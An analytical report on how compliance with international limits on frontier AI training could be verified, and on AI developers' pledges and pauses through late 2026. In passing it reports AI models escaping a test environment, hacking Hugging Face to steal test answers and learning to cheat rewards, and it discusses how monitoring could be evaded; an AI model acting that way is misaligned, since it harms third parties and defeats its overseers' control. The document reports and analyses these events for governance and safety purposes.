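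No one knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley does not think this proves that a whole monitoring system would be safe. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no filter can stop an intelligence agency from combining the answers with information from other sources.

He therefore proposes that the two sides test possible systems together before they negotiate. Laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would try to cheat the systems and extract secrets from them, under conditions agreed in advance. They would publish error rates where they could and leave the most sensitive work to a panel that both governments trusted. This would make it harder for opponents to raise new technical objections whenever an agreement came close.

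Seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests. An international group spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers may release several generations of models in a year, so Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The tests would also have to show whether a verification system gives warning before a developer has finished a model and copied it.

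## What can be observed and checked in frontier AI training

The joint tests Daley proposes would need a definite target, such as any training run above an agreed compute threshold. A run of a given size takes a certain amount of hardware and electricity, so anyone can work out roughly what monitors would look for.

### The size of a large run

Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, but during training it often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose it manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then

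chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds available)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the total is about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Newer chips reduce both the number of chips and the power a run needs. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems does about 2.5 times as much work as the previous generation's H100 and draws about 2 kilowatts with cooling. The same run would take about 130,000 of them and 260 megawatts. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could roughly halve both figures. A compute threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips or megawatts, so monitors have to know which chips a site has and how it uses them.

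Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers alone. That is enough to supply two of the example runs at once, or to finish one in about six weeks. Epoch AI also thinks smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be enough for two runs as well. But those chips are probably spread among many owners, and few of them appear in any record that an inspector could use.

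Monitors would also have to work quickly. The breakout time here is 90 days, because the developer can copy the weights once the run ends. If governments need two months to agree on a response, monitors have to notice the run within its first month, so a quarterly report would come too late.

### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three goals for monitors: locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that the results of tests on a finished model are authentic. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. This gives them a reason to hope that verification is possible, but they acknowledge how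 much of it doesn't work yet.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its size, its cooling equipment and the substation that feeds it. Taking them requires nobody's permission, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Power grid records, if the grid operator will share them, help a little more by showing how much electricity a site draws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

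Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so a register could begin at the factory and record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors would then visit data centres to count the chips, check for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. This could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

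An inspector can check a site's chip register by looking for a random sample of the chips it lists. If 1% of them are missing, a sample of 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, whether the register lists 30,000 chips or 300,000. At a site with 320,000 chips, though, 1% is 3,200 chips. The inspector can also test only whether the register is correct. Like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, she learns nothing about undeclared sites, and a register started now would have gaps for all the chips already missing.

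Chips could also report their own location. Several servers at known places would each send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. A slow reply can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer. The owner would reveal only a rough location, and no inspector would need to enter the building. The weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. MIRI's *Summary* of the work points out that manufacturers did not design current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting that key and using it to fake the location.

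### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once monitors know where the chips are, they can account for computing time much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. The operator declares every job, and monitors confirm as many of the declarations as they can. The site passes if the unconfirmed computing time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A site with 400,000 H100-equivalents has 864 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 694 million. If monitors confirm 90% of the site's work, the remaining 86 million chip-hours are only an eighth of what the run needs. But they would be more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so enforcing a lower threshold would require much more complete accounts of each site's work. Monitors would also have to add up the unconfirmed time across all sites. Ten such sites, each with 90% of its work confirmed, would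 together have enough unconfirmed time for the larger run.

Monitors can confirm a declared job by repeating part of it. During training, the operator periodically saves a snapshot of the model, along with the data and code that led from each snapshot to the next. Monitors pick some stretches at random, re-run them and compare the results with the saved snapshots. As with missing chips, if 1% of the stretches are false, re-running 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

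Re-running the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Monitors have to tolerate these differences, but not so much that a false record passes. They also need computers that both countries trust, because the snapshots, data and code are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider such a shared facility hard to achieve.

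A re-run tests only the work that the operator has declared. To check whether the chips did anything else, monitors could put a network tap on the cables between them. The tap copies the passing data and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that other data would almost certainly not match. Later the monitors check whether the declared jobs would have produced the same fingerprints. The operator can't change its account afterward, and nobody outside the building has to see the data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches how taps, sealed records and random re-runs could fit together.

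Power meters and similar sensors offer another way to estimate how heavily the chips are being used. They need no access to code, but different jobs can draw similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify training that a government was trying to disguise. Readings would be more useful if monitors could first see the code for some jobs and learn what readings each kind produces.

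Instead of looking for large training runs, monitors could also make them impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous numbers of updates, whereas chips that serve a finished model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. At the speed assumed earlier, an isolated group of 128 H100s could perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, or 1/2,500 of the example run's total. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The limits would be harder to set for services that take in video, because they legitimately need much more data.

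### Chips that report on themselves

The most informative check would use chips that keep a trustworthy record of what they run. Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs software in a sealed part of the system and lets the chip confirm which software ran. Companies use it to protect data from others who share the same servers. Using it between rival governments is much harder because each has to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip, and China would have doubts about Nvidia, as the United States would about Huawei.

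A separate monitoring processor might avoid some of this. The proposed design, FlexHEG, attaches a small secure computer to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. The monitoring processor has a simpler job than the AI chip, so the two sides could inspect its design more thoroughly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

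Sealed computing would also help ensure that test results are authentic. A government might secretly give outside evaluators a weaker model than the one it uses. The chips could prevent this by confirming that the tested model has the same weights as the one in use. Even then, the tests may miss a dangerous ability, and MIRI believes AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

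### People who know

A large training run involves engineers, technicians, managers and suppliers. If 200 people know that it breaks an agreement and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. The developer would probably choose those 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, even though they are simple, have precedents and could start soon.

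Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies between their accounts, without relying on anyone to come forward. Intelligence agencies could recruit informants or intercept messages, as they did to expose Khan's nuclear network. Unlike meters and taps, these methods can reveal a site that nobody declared.

Most governments now rely on AI developers to report on the capabilities of their own systems. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that European, American and Chinese measures all require such reports, and that the reports do not replace outside oversight.

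| Check | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and their rough power use | None for images; the grid's help for power records | Available, but can't identify the work |
| Chip register and inspections | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Sales records and entry to buildings | Could start now |
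| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Chips with well-protected keys | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Devices on the cables and trusted computers | Early tests |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Meters inside the site | Early tests |
| Re-run samples | Whether declared jobs really happened | Snapshots, data and code, on trusted computers | First pilots |
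| Secure hardware | What a chip ran | Chips or add-on processors that both sides trust | Basic versions exist, but a state might defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations anywhere, including at undeclared sites | Legal protection and staff who dare to speak | Could start now, with uncertain results |

### Six layers that may be worth two

Baker and colleagues organise most of these methods into six layers. Three are technical: secure features on the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-run samples. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They also describe the layers as largely independent, which would make several imperfect layers very effective together.

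Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a particular violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three human ones, the six layers work like two independent ones, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.5^2, or 75%.

The layers of verification are probably only partly independent, because one problem can defeat several of them. An undeclared data centre has no taps or sensors, and perhaps no secured chips. Taps and sensors may send their records to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster would compromise both. A government that frightens its engineers will silence whistleblowers and make interviews less useful, though intercepting messages depends less on people's willingness to speak. An agreement that already had taps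 and sensors would therefore gain more from good protection for whistleblowers than from another device in the same buildings.

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly accuses an honest site 2% of the time in a given year, about 11% of honest sites will face at least one accusation. Monitors could require two layers to agree before they accuse anyone. That would cut the share of honest sites accused each year to about 0.6%, while the chance of catching a real violation would fall from 98% to 89%. This seems worthwhile, since governments may stop cooperating with inspectors who falsely accuse them every year. But this rule too works only if the layers are independent, because a single software error could make two of them wrongly flag the same site.

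### How soon the tools could work

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that the job is hard:

- Developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute yields much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

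Harack and colleagues are still fairly hopeful. They conclude that countries can already verify some kinds of agreement, such as one to pool chips or money for a shared project, but can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres. They think that could change after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. In one scheme, countries would install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a neutral facility to run the confidential checks. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies don't want anyone to examine them.

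This analysis depends heavily on the first assumption. If many small sites can train a model together, monitors have to cover those sites too, which makes the scheme much larger and more expensive. Harack and colleagues accept this. Their forecast also depends on "serious effort", and nobody knows whether governments will make that effort.

Scher and Thiergart similarly think countries could verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, but only by giving inspectors a lot of physical access, because most of the less intrusive methods still need years of research. Baker and colleagues likewise expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers until that research makes substantial progress. The agreement between these three studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Miles Brundage is an author of two of them and Aaron Scher is an author of a different two.

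David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if countries agreed today to pause training, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. He describes himself as a non-expert and wrote the post with heavy use of AI, but the point makes sense. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. This would make an agreement much less costly, since the same chips that train models also earn money by serving them to customers.

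Researchers from the two most important countries, the US and China, have also started to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, ask how governments can turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and recommend research that both countries would trust. They note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing. They don't speak for their governments, but their shared description of the problem is a modest step towards the joint tests that Daley wants.

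### The 2026 pilots

Two small companies have moved from proposals to hardware. Both build the kind of technology they recommend, so their accounts need some caution.

The engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A useful tap must fingerprint data as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a test on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. Using one of the faster fingerprinting methods, a server with a 32-core processor kept pace when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but it fell behind when they were 512 bytes or less. A specialised network processor, which would have taken up less space, managed only about 162 gigabits a second.

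This is encouraging, because AI data centres mostly send large packets. But the design needs roughly one server for every link, and the newest links are four times as fast as the one in the test. Fingerprints of 16 bytes each would also fill about 7.6 terabytes of storage a day on a fully used link, even with packets of 9,000 bytes. The test used artificial traffic, and nobody tried to fool the system.

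Amodo Design has had more trouble with memory wipes, which would stop an operator from keeping an undeclared job in a chip's spare memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the monitor sends enough random numbers to fill the whole memory and then asks for them back. The operator can return them all only by storing them, which leaves no room for anything else. Amodo Design wants this to take minutes, without the monitor having to trust the operator's hardware. An early trial on one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A data centre could not stop work for a day for every check, and an operator could hide a great deal in 100 terabytes.

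Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing how well a whole verification system withstands attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to establish where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. The institute's specialists will try to break it. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid Computing, and the two sides agreed in advance to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months and has targets but no results yet.

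One target is to use power readings to estimate, to within 10%, how much computation the chips have done. That would be good engineering, but it might not be accurate enough for a treaty, because 10% of the chips in the example run is 32,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days. Accountants of nuclear material have the same problem at large reprocessing plants.

Lucid Computing acknowledges that this is far from a real agreement. The 16 chips are one twenty-thousandth of the number the example run needs. The company says that nobody has solved how to go from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure each one is installed properly. Its system also can't check undeclared chips. The company offers other researchers free use of a test cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish,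 though its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain AI chips.

Lucid Computing also cites a review by Amodo Design of the technology for re-running work. The algorithms have made significant progress, but the review graded the security of the trusted servers, the installation of taps and the physical audits as not on track, and found that nobody had begun to attack a complete system. The review is probably right, even though both firms sell engineering and so have an interest in finding that more is needed. Academic researchers tend to work on algorithms, which they can publish, and few of them have reason to spend a year installing hardware. An independent team that publishes failures is also the best answer to doubts about Lucid Computing's interest in the outcome, because its results will be better evidence than either company's current opinion.

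### A threshold that loses its grip

Even perfect monitoring of large runs would protect people only while dangerous models needed large runs. In Barnett's range of estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so this protection could last much longer at one end of the range than at the other. The table shows how many H100-equivalents, running for 90 days, would match the example run in later years. The middle column uses a value chosen from within the range.

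| Years later | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 320,000 chips, 450 MW |
| 1 | 107,000 chips, 150 MW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 5,400 chips, 7.5 MW |
| 2 | 36,000 chips, 50 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 90 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 3 | 12,000 chips, 17 MW | 320 chips, 0.5 MW | 1 or 2 chips |

The last entry is absurd, which is a good reason not to assume that the highest estimate could hold for years. But even the slow column is a problem, because Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The example run shrinks to about 5,000 chips in a little under four years at a factor of 3 a year, and in one year at a factor of 60.

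Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms. They would then have to monitor more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses, and the unconfirmed time at each site would matter more. A limit on large runs might also slow algorithmic improvement, since developers use large runs to find out which ideas work at scale, but it would not stop it, because much of the research happens in small experiments. A compute threshold is therefore best seen as a way to gain some years. How many depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody can predict well.

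Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, through post-training or by letting it work longer on each problem. A threshold that counts only the main run misses these gains, so a model that existed before an agreement could keep improving under it. Scher and Thiergart chose the main run partly because it is easier to analyse, but they expect that agreements may eventually have to cover later stages. Those stages can look much more like ordinary commercial use. Baker and colleagues caution that monitors may be able to prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, but somebody else has to work out whether a model of that size is safe.

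Training across several sites makes all of this harder. Scher and Thiergart mention 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium-sized facility. At the speed assumed earlier, completing the example run in 90 days would take 64 such facilities. Coordinating 64 sites in secret would be difficult, and each site adds another chance of a leak. But in two years, the equivalent run might need only seven sites, even at the slowest rate in the table.

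### Who would do the inspecting

An inspectorate would need people who understand chips, networks and the training of large models, and who can recognise when a plausible explanation is false. Few people have these skills. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May, held with the Center for AI Safety, of over 100 researchers and engineers who discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The meeting did not include everyone in the field, but few of those who attended would want a career checking serial numbers in data centres.

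The number of inspectors needed depends on how much of the checking technology can do. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, allowing for shifts and holidays. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 100 sites would therefore take 1,000 staff, plus the analysts who re-run samples and study the records. With good sensors, far fewer inspectors would be needed, and they could visit far less often. This is another reason why an early agreement is expensive when verification technology is weak.

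Pay would be a serious obstacle to hiring inspectors. Leading AI developers often pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year or more, several times what a United Nations agency usually pays technical staff. An agency could recruit people near the start or end of their careers, as regulators often do, or ask governments for a special pay scale. It could also borrow staff from the developers, but they would be inspecting either the company they expected to return to or its competitors. Inspectors who hope to be hired by a company they inspect have a similar conflict of interest.

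Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI could do some of the inspection. A model trusted by both governments could examine code and data and report only whether a developer had followed the rules. Unlike a human inspector, it would need no salary, and the governments could delete its memory after each inspection. They would first need to be confident that neither had tampered with the model and that a more capable model could not fool it.

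## Norms of restraint among AI developers

Most of the tools for monitoring frontier training are still in pilot tests, so any limit on training now depends largely on the developers' own restraint. AI companies have promised various kinds of restraint since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of rival laboratories said the whole field should slow down.

A norm against unrestrained frontier training would require more than promises. Developers would have to expect each other not to build more capable models faster than they can make them safe. They would also have to be able to recognise a violation, and the violator would have to lose staff, customers, investors or reputation.

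### Pledges from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have experts test their models for dangers before release, protect the weights from theft and share information about risks. None of these commitments limited what they could train. By mid-2024, 16 companies had signed.

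In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it. But without disclosure, other developers can't tell whether a company has broken its promise, so they can't disapprove when one does.

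At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, each promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the level it considered intolerable. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, had already cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

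The Seoul promise as written comes close to a norm against unrestrained training, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether that threshold has been reached. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework, with no visible consequences.

Two of the leading companies later made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it would announce this publicly. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. TIME reported that it dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

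The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be no safer. But when every promise has an exception for what rivals do, one company that abandons restraint can release all the others from their promises.

### A letter and two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July, of which 267 were anonymous. This suggests that some signers expected repercussions for speaking up.

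The open letter soon had more than 1,200 signers (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter's reason was that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

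Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each laboratory does better by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice. If rivals have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the penalty has to be more than 2. The signers were in effect asking for a way to detect violations.

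Both companies also voluntarily stopped some training. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a British government security test (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Each blamed its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards and may learn to cheat to get them. OpenAI then installed monitoring that automatically pauses a run if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

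These companies did show restraint under commercial pressure. But the restraint was brief, and each company kept selling its existing models in the meantime, so it probably cost them little. Each also had a practical reason to stop, because its models had just broken into other people's computers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

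OpenAI's own rules might have required a pause longer than two weeks. In its framework, the company promises to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, and several outside experts thought the breach may have shown that a model had reached it. OpenAI did not confirm this. Under this kind of promise, the company accused of a violation also decides whether one occurred.

### The September calls and the objections

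In August OpenAI said it would slow development of GPT-6 Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, but it released the model on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought the company was trying its best.

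On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and so did Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises three steps that Amodei proposed. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian ones. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid.

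David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if they were worried and to ask for nothing in return. He wants product liability to discipline AI companies, not a system of official approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He is partly right, since nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, but his argument doesn't address the dilemma described in the July letter. Liability also works best for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for, and the harm from an internet-wide botnet might meet neither condition.

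Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days of CEOs calling for one. He said that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already ruled out a pause because China would not join one.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that a few powerful laboratories in one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, would set limits for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Cohere competes with those laboratories, but so would any other company that the limits might shut out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

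Within days of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver. Whether or not the suit succeeds, developers now risk being sued for agreeing to hold back, but not for racing.

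Not every developer wanted an agreement. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to join one, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments that include outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The calls to slow down therefore led to a joint commitment on how companies check their work, which left the pace of development to them.

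### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders now work inside two of the laboratories, the clearest change since September. Amodei compared these outsiders to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and called their access the key step in verifying any promise about pace. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors.

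| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Scale or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | Six staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
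| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI has not matched it, because each team sees only what its agreed task requires. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

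If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, these terms allow Apollo to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A company can still withhold facts under such terms, but it is harder to conceal that it has done so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own working conditions essential.

Independence is harder to secure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and the two organisations have close social ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties, and it has worked from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI laboratories. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

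METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also reports that, in an earlier exercise, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The evaluators therefore look competent and fairly candid, but companies can end their access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

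When a norm concerns pace, what they examine matters as much as their independence. The assignments at OpenAI concern whether models misbehave and whether safeguards catch it. None covers how fast the company is increasing its models' capabilities, so even a perfect report would not show whether OpenAI had slowed down.

### Looking for a slowdown

If the leading companies had slowed down much, their models' benchmark scores might have risen more slowly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 67 days after GPT-6 Astra, and it scored 174, according to Epoch AI's brief of 11 November. On the earlier trend, that five-point gain would have taken about 130 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record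 by 17 November.

Two record scores are too few to prove that progress sped up, and developers may have done most of the training for the November models before the September statements. The index is also too coarse to detect a brief pause, since two weeks of lost progress would lower the best score by about half a point. Even if the pace had halved on the day of Amodei's essay, the best score by early December would be only about 1.6 points below the trend, much less than the gap between two successive records. The scores give no sign of a slowdown, but they don't rule out a modest one that has yet to reach the market.

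Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This doesn't show a norm of restraint, since flat revenue could reflect competition or weaker demand, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The companies' fundraising plans are a better guide to their intentions. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It filed to go public in late October, six weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown. OpenAI postponed its own stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a real concession, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Investors who pay these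 prices expect much more capable models, probably soon.

The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with their statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI was resisting mandatory audits in some states shortly before it volunteered for audits whose terms it could negotiate, though it says it prefers one national set of safety standards to many state ones.

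### What kind of norm exists

Many people working on frontier AI now agree that developers should be able to slow down and should react when a model escapes control. This is more agreement than existed in 2023, but it does not cover how much anyone should slow down. The American government opposes even the general idea, and Meta's leadership seems to as well.

A violation would be hard to recognise. Someone who implants an edited embryo has plainly broken a norm, but nobody has said what pace of AI development is too fast. OpenAI released Astra three days before its chief scientist warned against continued scaling at full speed. Observers could see the release as a violation, as sensible after a delay, or as the kind of release the warning was meant to prevent in future.

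The companies have also faced few consequences for racing so far. A few researchers have resigned in protest, and some colleagues have publicly supported them without leaving. Objections inside a company can be ignored. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. Private objections from colleagues also failed to stop He Jiankui. He lost his job and went to prison once the births were public, whereas investors were still offering OpenAI tens of billions of dollars.

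So a norm of reporting and responding to incidents may be forming. A norm against unrestrained frontier training does not yet exist.

### Why genome editing has the stronger norm

| | Heritable genome editing | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Able actors | Many clinics, once the method is reliable | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Money at stake | Tens of millions of dollars invested | Tens of billions a year in revenue, and valuations above $1 trillion |
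| State demand | Almost none | Strong in the United States and China |
| Licences and law | Bans in at least 70 countries; patent licences that forbid it | No general licence for training; officials have sometimes delayed releases |
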